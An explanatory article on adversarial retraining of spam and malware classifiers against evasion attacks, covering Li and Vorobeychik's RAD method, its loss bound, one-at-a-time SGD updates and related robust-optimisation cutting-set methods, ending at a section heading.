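# Adversarial retraining one instance at a time with stochastic gradient descent, and which guarantees survive

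## What are evasion attacks, and how can a classifier be retrained against them?

In an evasion attack, an attacker tries to get a harmful input past a classifier by changing the input, without altering the classifier or its training data. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, or a malware author might rearrange a file until a scanner passes it. The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on inputs that evaded it, or would evade it, with their correct labels. The attackers then adapt to the new classifier, and much of the theory concerns what the defender can rely on once this cycle stops.

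NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first demonstrations of evasion attacks against linear spam filters to 2004 and effective attacks on neural networks to 2013. Most research studies computer-optimised attacks, but real attackers often use cruder methods. In one case that NIST describes, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. NIST counts training on adversarial examples among the most promising defences, though it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

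### The filter and its training

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, set up the problem with a filter for spam or malware. The filter's input is a feature vector $x$, which is often binary, with an entry equal to 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. Each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for malicious and $-1$ for benign. The filter has adjustable weights $w$ and computes a score $f_w(x)$. It classifies the input as malicious if the score is positive and benign if it is negative.

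A loss function $l(f_w(x), y)$ measures how badly the score misses the label. A common choice is the hinge loss, $\max\{0,\,1 - y f_w(x)\}$, which is zero once the score lies on the correct side by at least 1. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(w) = \sum_i l(f_w(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_p^p .$$

The last term, the regulariser, penalises large weights and so discourages the filter from fitting quirks of the training set.

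Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers such a sum through many small changes to the weights, each computed from one example or a small batch. Leaving the regulariser aside, a step on the single example $(x_i, y_i)$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w\, l(f_w(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the score is linear, $f_w(x) = w \cdot x$, and the loss is the hinge loss, the step amounts to adding $\eta\, y_i x_i$ to the weights whenever $y_i f_w(x_i)$ is below 1, and to doing nothing otherwise.

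A toy spam filter gives the words "prize", "transfer" and "meeting" weights of 1, 0.5 and −2. A spam message with "prize" and "transfer" scores 1.5, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to −0.5 and the message gets through. It is now an *evading instance*, a malicious input that the current classifier labels benign. One SGD step on it with $\eta = 0.2$ raises all three weights by 0.2, to 1.2, 0.7 and −1.8. The message now scores 0.1, and the filter blocks it again. But a message with only "prize" and "meeting" scores −0.6, so the spammer can evade the retrained filter by dropping "transfer".

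### Adversarial risk, and why it is hard to minimise

To describe the spammer's side, Li and Vorobeychik use an *attack oracle* $O(w, x)$, a procedure that takes the current classifier and a malicious instance and returns the version the attacker would submit. If no change is worth making, it returns $x$ itself. The oracle can be an optimisation routine or, as Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, point out, a model built from experiments on how people evade filters. The defender would then like to minimise the *adversarial risk*:

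$$L_A(w; O) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l(f_w(x_i), -1) \;+ \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} l\big(f_w(O(w, x_i)), +1\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_p^p .$$

The first sum is the loss on unmodified benign data. The second is the loss on each malicious instance after its sender has responded to the filter. The formula assumes that benign senders do not react to the filter, that each malicious training example is what its sender would ideally send if there were no filter, and that the defender has a correct model of how malicious senders respond. Because the risk is a sum over training data, it is only a proxy for the loss on future messages.

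In the second sum, $w$ appears in both the score and the oracle, so the examples change with $w$, whereas ordinary training theory assumes they are fixed. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes the general phenomenon as "The model moves the data." In the standard formalism, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), $D(w)$ is the distribution of data that appears once a model with weights $w$ is in use. The goal is to minimise the expected loss of $w$ on $D(w)$. Repeated retraining instead finds the best weights for the data that the *previous* model produced.

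Retraining can converge without reaching the minimum risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\theta$ is the parameter of the model that predicts the coin. Under squared loss, retraining converges to $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the risk is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. When $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, these values are 0.25 and about 0.33.

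The same gap shows up in gradients. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, split the gradient of the loss on an attacked input into two parts. With $x' = O(w, x)$,

$$\frac{dl}{dw} = \frac{\partial l}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial l}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial w}.$$

The direct part treats the attack as a fixed data point, while the indirect part accounts for how the attack would change if the weights changed. An SGD step on an attack that the defender has already found uses only the direct part. In a binary feature space, the attacker's response jumps from one set of words to another, so the indirect part often has no useful derivative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes a similar limit in its own method, whose gradient does not account for how the adversary would react to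 a change in parameters.

Geary and colleagues tested how much the missing part of the gradient matters by training small neural networks on nine tabular datasets with and without it, using the same attack model in training. The full gradient gave higher accuracy under attack on seven of the nine datasets, each time by less than five percentage points. On one of the other two, its accuracy was far lower, at 64.5% against 86.0%. They conclude that the full gradient is consistently better, which seems too strong given that result.

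Retraining is also useful in practice because optimal attacks and defenses are hard to compute. Li and Vorobeychik cite earlier work showing that finding a minimum-cost evasion is NP-hard (in effect, intractable in the worst case) even for a linear classifier with binary features. For the defender, *Strategic Classification* (2015) shows that even approximating the best payoff a classifier can achieve is NP-hard for general costs of changing an input. Li and Vorobeychik give an exact method for linear filters, based on integer programming, but it scales only to dozens of features.

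### Two kinds of attacker

Nothing so far restricts the oracle. The guarantees a defender can prove depend on the attacker's goal, which the literature models in two main ways.

One is an attacker who trades evasion against the cost of changing the input. Li and Vorobeychik model this as

$$O(w, x) = \arg\min_{x'} \; \min\{0, f_w(x')\} + c(x', x),$$

where $c(x', x)$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$. The inner minimum means that a lower score brings no benefit until the message crosses into benign territory. If no evasion is worth its cost, the attacker sends the original. In a variant, the attacker looks for the cheapest change that gets through and gives up if it exceeds a budget. *Strategic Classification* uses a fixed reward for crossing the boundary, so its attacker never pays more than the reward is worth.

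These responses are simple to define but easy to miscalculate. On a bank-customer dataset with a linear classifier, Geary and colleagues found that a standard gradient-based approximation of the response moved 3% of the points across the boundary, while their own solver moved 24%. A defender who trained against the approximation would prepare for a much weaker attacker than the one in the model.

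The other attacker simply maximises the defender's loss within a fixed set of permitted changes. Write $S(x)$ for the versions of $x$ that the attacker may submit. The adversarial risk then becomes the *robust loss*:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l(f_w(x_i), -1) \;+ \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} l(f_w(x'), +1) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_p^p .$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max form the reference point for image classifiers. In their version, the attacker may alter examples of every class, and $S(x)$ contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived for logistic loss. If each feature may move by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss on a malicious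 example is $\log(1 + \exp(\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - w\cdot x - b))$, where $b$ is a constant offset in the score. This expression no longer contains a maximum over attacks, so ordinary training can minimise it.

In the toy filter with its original weights, the two attackers act differently when $S(x)$ allows several changes. The spammer who wants to evade the filter with the fewest changes adds "meeting" and stops at a score of −0.5. A loss maximiser allowed three changes also deletes "prize" and "transfer", because that lowers the score to −2. Without those two words the message no longer works as spam, so $S(x)$ must exclude such changes.

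It is nevertheless easier to prove results about the loss maximiser. At a maximum, the small moves still open to the attacker do not raise the loss to first order, so the indirect part of the gradient is zero. Danskin's theorem, a classical result on functions defined by a maximum, shows that for continuously differentiable losses, the gradient at a worst-case input gives a descent direction for the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions fail for their networks, which are not smooth and for which they find only approximate maxima, but they still saw the loss fall steadily in training. The indirect part generally remains when the attacker weighs its gain against how much it must change the input, because such an attacker stops once further change is not worthwhile, and the defender's loss could still rise from there.

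A low robust loss also guarantees a low loss against every milder attacker who stays inside $S(x)$, since no response there can cause a loss above the maximum. But training against the maximum makes the classifier cautious, which lowers its accuracy when there is no attack. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained an image classifier on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset against an attacker who maximises the loss. Its accuracy was 45.5% against that attacker and averaged 69.9% against attackers who each wanted one particular wrong label per class. With no attacker, it reached 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for a normally trained model. Li and Vorobeychik similarly call the loss-maximising model of the attacker overly conservative, particularly when the loss is only an upper bound on the number of errors.

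*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that the defender and the attacker should have separate objectives. The defender should minimise a smooth loss that bounds the error rate from above, but an attacker who maximises that loss does not necessarily maximise errors. This problem mostly disappears for a two-label filter. Lowering a malicious message's score never lowers its loss, so the lowest-scoring message in $S(x)$ has both the highest loss and the best chance of getting through.

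### Three ways to retrain, and a claim about them

*Full retraining*, which Li and Vorobeychik call RAD, fits the classifier to the original training data and every attack found so far. The defender then runs the oracle against the new classifier, adds any new attacks to the training data, and repeats until none appear.

*One-at-a-time updating* adds a single newly found evading instance to the pool, then adjusts the existing classifier's weights with SGD steps on that instance before searching for the next one.

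*Interleaved adversarial training* generates attacks against the current weights at each training step, takes a gradient step on those attacks, and then discards them instead of accumulating them.

Li and Vorobeychik prove that, with full retraining, RAD's training loss on the pool when it stops is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk any weights could achieve, so reducing the loss lowers the bound. One short paragraph in Section 6.2 of their paper extends the discussion to gradient methods. They write that RAD "works particularly well with online methods, such as stochastic gradient descent", because the defender has to take gradient steps only on attacks just added to the pool, which can go in "one at a time until convergence". The same point appeared in the 2016 preprint by Li and colleagues.

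The 2018 version adds a contrast with interleaved training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had scaled up in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Li and Vorobeychik write that those approaches "lose the theoretical guarantees described above", particularly when synthetic attacks replace original instances, as in Kurakin and colleagues' method. Their paragraph contains no proof of the claims to be tested. They imply that single-instance SGD steps keep the bound, and they assert that interleaving loses it and that replacing original data makes matters worse.

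## What does retraining on every attack found so far guarantee?

Li and Vorobeychik prove their bound for full retraining (RAD). The proof is short, but each step depends on some feature of the procedure, so a method that uses less computation can rely on the proof only if it keeps those features.

### The algorithm

For each malicious training instance $x_i$, RAD keeps a list $N_i$ of the attacks found so far that started from $x_i$. The lists begin empty, and the defender then repeats three steps:

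1. Train the classifier on the original data together with all the lists. This gives weights $w$.
2. For each malicious instance, run the oracle against $w$ to get $x' = O(w, x_i)$. If $x'$ is neither $x_i$ itself nor already in $N_i$, add it to $N_i$.
3. If step 2 added nothing, stop and return $w$. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Training here means minimising the *pool loss*,

$$L_N(w) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l(f_w(x_i), -1) \;+ \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\;\sum_{x' \in N_i \cup \{x_i\}} l(f_w(x'), +1) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_p^p .$$

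In the toy filter, the first attack adds "meeting" to the spam message, so that version goes on the message's list and the defender retrains. If the spammer's best response to the new filter is to send only "prize" and "meeting", that version goes on the list too. The pool then holds three versions of the message, and the next filter is trained on all of them. The oracle always starts from the original message, not the latest attack.

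Step 2 can find no new evasions because no spammer has one worth its cost. It can also find none because the evasions that still work are already in the pool and the classifier has failed to fit them, perhaps because they look just like ordinary mail. So some attacks may still get through when RAD stops.

### The proof

Let $\hat w$ be the weights that RAD returns. Since the last round added nothing, the pool is closed: for every malicious instance, the attacker's response to $\hat w$ is already in $N_i \cup \{x_i\}$. The pool loss therefore contains a term for that response, along with terms for the other versions of the message. If the loss function is never negative, the other terms can only add to the total, so

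$$\sum_{x' \in N_i \cup \{x_i\}} l(f_{\hat w}(x'), +1) \;\ge\; l\big(f_{\hat w}(O(\hat w, x_i)), +1\big).$$

The hinge loss and the logistic loss both qualify. Adding up this inequality over all malicious instances, and then adding the benign loss and the regulariser to each side, gives

$$L_N(\hat w) \ge L_A(\hat w; O).$$

The benign loss and the regulariser are the same on the two sides because RAD only adds data. Li and Vorobeychik warn in a footnote that the guarantee no longer holds if one removes or reweights the added attacks, for example to restore the original balance of malicious and benign data.

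The bound also depends on the pool loss being a sum. Suppose the data contain one benign message and one spam message, and the pool holds ten versions of the spam. The current attack has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0. Leaving out the regulariser, the pool loss and the adversarial risk are both 1. If the defender averages instead, the pool loss is 1/11, or about 0.09, while the average adversarial risk over the two messages is 0.5, so the bound fails. Machine-learning software often reports averages, so a defender who wants the bound has to convert them to sums.

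Duplicates can cause a similar mistake. Two spammers may send the same evasive message, which then appears twice in the adversarial risk. If the defender merges the spammers' lists and deletes the copy, the pool loss counts the message only once and may fall below the risk. The paper's proof avoids this by summing over each spammer's list separately.

Two easy facts complete the argument. The risk of $\hat w$ cannot be lower than $L_A^*(O)$, the lowest adversarial risk that any weights achieve. And if training found the exact minimum of the pool loss, no other weights have a lower pool loss than $\hat w$. So for every $w$,

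$$L_N(w) \;\ge\; L_N(\hat w) \;\ge\; L_A(\hat w; O) \;\ge\; L_A^*(O).$$

Li and Vorobeychik's proposition gives only the two ends of this chain, $L_N(w) \ge L_A^*(O)$. On its own, this inequality shows that some good classifier exists, but not that RAD has found one. The middle of the chain is more useful because it bounds the risk of the classifier that the defender is about to use.

The middle also holds under weaker assumptions. Exact minimisation is needed only for the left-hand end, where the claim covers all weights. If training stops short of the minimum but the oracle finds nothing new against the resulting weights, the pool is closed for those weights, and their pool loss still bounds their risk. This matters for neural networks because a defender can rarely be sure that training has reached a minimum.

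The defender cannot change the weights after the last check and keep the guarantee. In Li and colleagues' 2016 listing, the defender retrains once more after the oracle finds no new attacks. A deterministic trainer would return the same weights, because the pool has not changed. But a trainer that starts from random weights might return a classifier that the oracle has never attacked. In the 2018 listing, the defender avoids this problem by training first and checking afterwards.

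### How much the bound is worth

The pool loss exceeds the returned classifier's adversarial risk by the total loss on the versions that the attacker would not send now. Suppose one spam message has three versions in the final pool. The original scores 1.5, an old attack scores 0.4 and the current attack scores −0.2, so their hinge losses are 0, 0.6 and 1.2. This message contributes 1.8 to the pool loss but only 1.2 to the adversarial risk, and the difference of 0.6 is the loss on the old attack.

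Old attacks also make up a growing share of the training data. If half of the original messages are spam, the pool after 20 rounds could hold 20 malicious messages for every benign one. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that RAD gives malicious instances more importance in training, and report that this does not appear to do much harm when there is no attack.

The defender does not need the pool loss as a certificate. The last round of RAD already computes the attacker's response to $\hat w$ for every malicious instance, so the defender can add up the losses on those responses and get $L_A(\hat w; O)$ exactly. This sum is also an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, and it is never looser than the pool loss. The proposition is better read as an explanation of why retraining works, because it shows that a low pool loss implies a low adversarial risk once the pool is closed.

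The proposition does not show that $\hat w$ is close to the best classifier. A filter trained with RAD may block legitimate mail because it resembles an attack that spammers no longer use, and the proposition does not limit how much harm this does. The guarantee is even weaker for weights other than $\hat w$. Their pool loss bounds the lowest achievable risk but not their own risk, since they may be vulnerable to attacks that the oracle has never searched for.

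### Does the process stop?

All of this assumes that RAD terminates. Li and colleagues prove that it does if the oracle has finitely many possible outputs, because every round except the last adds at least one new attack to some list, and the number of possible attacks is finite. A filter with binary features always meets this condition, but the proof gives no practical limit on the time required. Thirty binary features allow about a billion different messages, and 2,000 allow a 603-digit number of messages. Methods of this kind can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

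With continuous features, RAD may never stop. Consider a classifier that takes one number between 0 and 1, with a benign example at 0 and a malicious example at 1. Training puts the threshold halfway between the benign example and the nearest malicious one, and the attacker moves exactly to the threshold, which counts as benign. The attacks land at 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and never repeat. If the attacker will move by at most 0.9, however, RAD stops when the threshold reaches 1/16, because getting there from 1 takes a move of 0.9375.

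Li and Vorobeychik suggest that a defender can also cap the number of rounds, or stop once the weights barely change. Under either rule, retraining can stop while attacks are still missing from the pool, so the proposition no longer applies. A stopping rule based on the loss would still give a bound. Suppose there are $B$ malicious instances, and retraining stops once the loss on each missing attack is at most $\epsilon$ above the highest loss on any version of the same message already in the pool. By the argument above, the risk of the returned classifier is then at most the pool loss plus $B\epsilon$.

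### The same loop in robust optimisation

Engineers use a tolerance of this sort in a closely related method. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, consider a designer who chooses variables $v$ to minimise a cost $c^\top v$ and must satisfy

$$\sup_{u \in U} f_i(v, u) \le 0, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Here $u$ stands for whatever the designer does not know exactly, such as the true positions of the antennas in an array, and the supremum is the worst case over the set $U$ of possible values. The designer first solves the problem for a finite list of scenarios. A *pessimizing oracle* then looks for the value of $u$ that violates each constraint the most. The designer adds the violating values to the list and repeats both steps until the largest violation is below a tolerance $V_{\text{tol}}$. Mutapcic and Boyd do not claim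 the idea is new. When the constraints are linear in $v$, it is Kelley's classical cutting-plane method.

The scenario list corresponds to RAD's pool, but it gives a bound in the opposite direction. A problem with only some of the constraints is easier than the full problem, so its optimal cost is a *lower* bound on the robust optimum. If its solution violates none of the full problem's constraints, that solution is also optimal for the full problem. If it violates them by at most $V$, the robust optimum is at most $\beta V$ above the lower bound, for a constant $\beta$ that the designer can compute from any strictly feasible design. This bounds the robust optimum on both sides, which RAD does not do.

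The difference comes from how RAD treats old attacks. Suppose the defender charged each spammer only for the worst version in the pool, and minimised

$$M_N(w) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} l(f_w(x_i), -1) \;+ \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} \max_{x' \in N_i \cup \{x_i\}} l(f_w(x'), +1) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_p^p .$$

If the attacker maximises the defender's loss, $M_N(w)$ never exceeds the robust loss $L_{\text{rob}}(w)$, because $M_N$ takes the maximum over fewer attacks. Once the pool is closed for the minimiser $\hat w$ of $M_N$, the two losses are equal at $\hat w$. Then $L_{\text{rob}}(\hat w) = M_N(\hat w) \le M_N(w) \le L_{\text{rob}}(w)$ for every $w$, so $\hat w$ also minimises the robust loss.

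This argument fails for an attacker who weighs evasion against cost. The pool may hold an old attack that would cause the defender a greater loss than the attacker's current response, so $M_N(w)$ can exceed the true risk. It is still an upper bound, because the current response is also in the pool, and it is tighter than RAD's. In the example with hinge losses of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the maximum is 1.2, which equals the current attacker's contribution to the risk. RAD's sum is more convenient, because any ordinary learning algorithm can minimise it without modification. Li and Vorobeychik describe this as perhaps the most appealing aspect of their approach.

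SMA, the mixed-integer method in Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), has another way of counting the defender's loss from the attacks in the pool. The program contains a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a spammer with a known attack. Constraints force each spammer to pick the attack that is best for the spammer, given the filter's weights, and only that attack counts toward the defender's loss. After each solution, the method computes new attacks against the resulting filter and adds them to the program.

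This models the attacker faithfully, but the program still includes only the attacks found so far. For some weights, the spammer's best listed attack may hurt the defender more than the unlisted attack the spammer would actually send, so the program can wrongly reject those weights. Li and Vorobeychik described the result as locally optimal in 2014, which looks safer than the 2018 paper's description of it as optimal.

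Mutapcic and Boyd also bound the number of rounds. As long as the loop continues, each solution violates some constraint by more than $V_{\text{tol}}$, and every later solution has to satisfy that constraint for the scenario just added. If the constraints change by at most $G$ per unit of distance, any two solutions must be more than $V_{\text{tol}}/G$ apart. Only so many points with that spacing fit into a ball of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions, which gives

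$$K \le \left(\frac{RG}{V_{\text{tol}}} + 1\right)^n .$$

The stated bound has $RG$ where the packing argument gives $2RG$, because the proof uses the diameter of the small balls as if it were the radius. Correcting this does not change the conclusion, since even the smaller formula allows about $10^{31}$ rounds with 30 variables and $RG/V_{\text{tol}} = 10$.

Mutapcic and Boyd note that the actual number of rounds is usually far smaller. In their design for 40 antennas, the method reached a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ in 20 rounds and had a very good solution after 10. For neural networks, *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) describes a cutting-plane method that runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the main improvements often come in the first 15 to 20.

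They also found that most of the work in each round is avoidable, because consecutive problems differ by only a few constraints and the solver can start from the previous solution. In one test problem with 50 variables, this "warm start" cut the total over 20 rounds from 622 solver steps to 124. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) goes further and replaces the full solution in each round with updates that take less computation.

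### When the oracle is imperfect

Cutting-set methods lose their guarantee if the oracle can miss the worst case. Mutapcic and Boyd point out that the designer then underestimates the violations and may stop too early. RAD has the same weakness, which Li and Vorobeychik list first among the limits of their proposition. Real attackers may find better evasions than an approximate oracle does. They add that the proposition assumes a unique best response, whereas an attacker may have several equally good options. If the oracle always returns the same one and a real spammer picks another, the pool may not contain the spammer's message.

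Their own oracle is a local search called *coordinate greedy*. It starts from the malicious instance, picks a feature at random, and changes that feature if doing so lowers

$$Q(x') = f_w(x') + c(x', x),$$

the classifier's score plus the cost of the changes. With binary features, the search tries both values and keeps the better one. With continuous features, it takes a small gradient step along the chosen coordinate. When the improvement becomes small, the search stops. If the resulting message still scores as malicious, the oracle returns the original.

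The formula for $Q$ replaces the term $\min\{0, f_w(x')\}$ in the attacker's objective with the score $f_w(x')$ itself, which is easier to minimise. Li and Vorobeychik prove that when evasion is worthwhile, the best solution under $Q$ also evades the filter and is as good for the attacker as the best solution under the original objective.

A greedy search can get stuck at a point where no single change helps but two changes together would. The oracle therefore repeats the search from $L$ random starting points and keeps the best result. If the feature space is finite, enough restarts will find the optimum, though this may take exponentially long. In tests on several types of classifier, Li and colleagues found that the failure probability $p_L$ fell towards zero after relatively few restarts.

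They then extend the bound to this imperfect oracle. The extended version counts misclassifications, so it requires a training loss that is at least 1 on every error, as the hinge loss is. With $B$ malicious instances, it holds with probability at least $1 - p$ once the defender adds a slack of

$$\delta = B p_L + \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\ln^2 p - 8 B p_L \ln p} - \ln p\right)$$

to the pool loss.

With 100 malicious instances, an oracle that fails 1% of the time, and 95% confidence ($p = 0.05$, so $\ln p \approx -2.996$), the expected number of failures, $B p_L$, is 1. The square root is $\sqrt{8.97 + 23.97} \approx 5.74$, and the slack is $1 + (5.74 + 3.00)/2 \approx 5.4$ errors. If the oracle never fails, the formula gives a slack of 3.0 errors, although the true slack is zero.

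The excess comes from the Chernoff bound, a general-purpose inequality for sums of random events. If the oracle fails independently on each instance, the exact binomial probability of more than three failures in 100 is below 2%, so a slack of 3 would be enough in the example. With more data, the formula's slack is a smaller share of the instances. For 10,000 malicious instances and the same failure rate, it is about 126 errors, or 1.3% of the instances, compared with 5.4% in the example.

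A more serious difficulty is that the oracle's failure rate may change as RAD retrains the classifier. RAD stops when the oracle finds nothing new, which can happen because the oracle searches badly on the current classifier. A failure rate measured on ordinary classifiers could then be too low for the one that RAD returns. A sensible check would be to run a stronger search, with many more restarts, against the final classifier. Mutapcic and Boyd recommend much the same for their method, where the designer can run the oracle at maximum effort when testing whether to stop.

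### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested RAD in 2016 on Enron emails and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The classifiers were small by present standards: logistic regression, linear support vector machines (SVMs), naive Bayes, and neural networks with one or three hidden layers. The attacker faced a penalty that grew exponentially with distance from the original instance, and the experimenters varied how sharply it grew. In the experiments reported in 2018, RAD met its stopping condition within 5 to 20 rounds.

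To see how much RAD loses by minimising only an upper bound, Li and colleagues compared it with SMA on Enron emails with 30 binary features. They measured performance with the $F_1$ score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are really spam (precision) with the share of spam that the filter catches (recall). RAD did nearly as well as SMA and ran much faster, while an ordinary SVM was considerably easier to evade. This is the most direct evidence that the looseness of the bound does little harm in practice, but the problem is small and SMA is itself an imperfect benchmark, because it groups the spammers into 100 clusters and often computes attacks only approximately to stay tractable.

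RAD itself handled much larger problems, with 2,000 features for Enron and 784 for MNIST in the main experiments. Without retraining, performance dropped as the attacker's penalty for making changes fell, more so on Enron than on MNIST. With RAD, accuracy, precision and recall stayed high and hardly depended on that penalty. RAD also worked in a test with several classes, where the attacker altered images of the digits 1 and 4 so that the classifier would label them 2 or 7.

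Without retraining, neural networks were harder to evade than linear classifiers on continuous features, but the three-layer network was the easiest to evade on binary Enron data. In all these tests, the simulated attacker used the same cost model and attack formulation as the one in training. The results therefore show that RAD defends well against the kind of attack used in training, but they cannot reveal attacks that the search tends to miss.

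On unattacked MNIST images, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra malicious examples make the classifier more robust to noise. The CIFAR-10 results of Ehrenberg and colleagues show that other adversarial training can make a classifier worse on unattacked images.

Another test replaced the optimising attacker with a model of how people behave. The data came from *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016), which recruited 265 people on the crowd-work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, a participant had up to 20 attempts to edit one of ten spam or phishing emails so that it passed a filter while staying close to the original. They completed 482 tasks and earned one to five dollars for each, depending on their best score.

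People struggled to evade the filter. It blocked 77% of their submissions when it worked normally and 82% when it reversed 10% of its decisions at random. Substitutions of one or two characters made up over 45% of their edits, and synonyms made up less than 3%.

From these records, Ke and colleagues built a synthetic evader, a model that predicts which words a person will change next. Its individual predictions were over 97% accurate in cross-validation, but they considered this insufficient evidence and also checked whether the model reproduced the participants' overall results. The average score on the normal filter was 29.9 for the model and 26.9 for people, and on the noisy filter it was 20.8 for the model and 20.3 for people.

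Li and colleagues used this evader as RAD's oracle to retrain an SVM, then tested the SVM on the emails that people had written. RAD improved recall. The human attacks were much weaker than the computed ones, so Li and colleagues concluded that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk in many settings.

However, the recorded emails cannot show how people would have adapted to the retrained filter, because the participants in the human experiment were trying to get past the original filter and never saw the retrained one. Li and colleagues describe the original filter as an SVM, while Ke and colleagues state that they used naive Bayes, but the limitation applies in either case.

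In the 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik tested more generally how the defense holds up when attackers behave differently from the attacker model used in training. They report "considerable robustness" to several such modeling errors. This evidence is purely experimental, because the proposition covers only the oracle that the defender trained with. If real attackers respond differently, the pool may be closed for the model's attacks but still lack the attacks they use.

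## How does adding one malicious instance at a time work, and what does it still guarantee?

Updating on one instance at a time is meant to save the defender from refitting the classifier to the whole pool in every round. Li and Vorobeychik describe it in only two sentences, without pseudocode, and don't specify which data the gradient steps use or what exactly has to converge.

### Two readings of the method

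On a literal reading, the defender takes gradient steps on the new attack and on nothing else:

```
w ← weights fitted to the original data
pool ← original data
loop:
    look for a malicious x_i whose response x' = O(w, x_i)
        evades w and is not yet in the pool
    if there is none: return w
    add x' to the pool with the label +1
    repeat  w ← w − η ∇l(f_w(x'), +1)
        until x' no longer evades
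```

The defender then uses the pool of past attacks only to check whether an attack is new. With a linear filter and the hinge loss, each step raises the score of $x'$ by $\eta\lVert x'\rVert^2$, so the inner loop ends after a predictable number of steps.

On a looser reading, the new attack joins the pool and SGD carries on over the whole pool from the current weights. Only the inner loop changes:

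```
    repeat k times:
        draw (x, y) at random from the pool
        w ← w − η ∇l(f_w(x), y)
```

The wording fits the literal reading better. The looser reading is closer to full retraining, because its steps are meant to lower the pool loss, the quantity in Li and Vorobeychik's bound. If $k$ is large enough for SGD to reach the minimum, the method amounts to full retraining with a warm start and one new attack per round.

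How much computation either version saves depends on how many gradient steps follow each attack. Suppose the original data contain 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them malicious, and full retraining fits the classifier ten times, with 20 passes over the pool each time. If 1,000 attacks are added after each fit except the last, the pool grows to 19,000 examples and training takes 2.9 million gradient computations, including 200,000 for the initial fit. Starting from the same initial fit, taking five steps on each of the 9,000 attacks would add only 45,000 computations. Taking fifty steps after each attack, on examples drawn at random from the pool, would add 450,000. But a full pass over the pool after each attack would add about 130 million, far more than full retraining takes.

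The savings also shrink if the oracle is slow. Full retraining calls it 10,000 times in this example. One-at-a-time updating needs at least as many calls, with at least one for each of the 9,000 attacks and 1,000 for the final check, plus one for every message that has no working attack. The defender also cannot prepare many attacks in advance, since each update changes the classifier that the next attack must evade.

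### The bound when training is inexact

SGD rarely reaches an exact minimum, but when the pool is closed, the pool loss of the weights $\hat w$ it returns still bounds their own adversarial risk, as under full retraining. However, Li and Vorobeychik's claim that $L_N(w) \ge L_A^*(O)$ for *every* $w$ can fail, as a small example shows.

A spammer has two disguises for a message, $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (-2,1)$, and always sends the one with the lower score, choosing $a$ in a tie. The filter is linear and lets a message through if it scores 0 or less. The regulariser is $0.01\lVert w\rVert^2$. The example leaves out benign mail and the undisguised message. At $w = (0,1)$, disguise $a$ scores 0 and gets through. The defender adds it to the pool and takes a single hinge-loss step of size 0.1, without the regulariser, which gives $\hat w = (0.1, 1)$. Now $a$ scores 0.1 and $b$ scores 0.8. The spammer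 would still send $a$, which is already in the pool, so the pool is closed.

At $\hat w$, the pool loss and the adversarial risk are both about 0.91, so the bound holds. But the weights $(1,0)$ have a pool loss of only 0.01, because $a$ is the only attack in the pool and they fit it perfectly. That is a tenth of the lowest achievable adversarial risk, which it should bound. The lowest risk is 0.1, at $w = (1,3)$, where both disguises score exactly 1. This could not happen with exact training, because the trainer would have returned $(1,0)$, the spammer would have responded with $b$, and the pool would not have been closed.

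A training error of known size costs no more than that size. If the pool loss of $\hat w$ is at most $g$ above the minimum, then for every $w$

$$L_N(w) \;\ge\; L_N(\hat w) - g \;\ge\; L_A^*(O) - g .$$

For a linear filter with a convex loss, standard solvers can put an upper limit on $g$. For a neural network, there is usually no way to know $g$, so the defender has to rely on the bound for $\hat w$ alone.

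SGD users often deploy the average of the weights from many steps. The oracle may find attacks against this average that it would not have found against the weights from any single step, so users would need to run it on the average before relying on the pool loss.

### Two disguises and a stopping rule that fails

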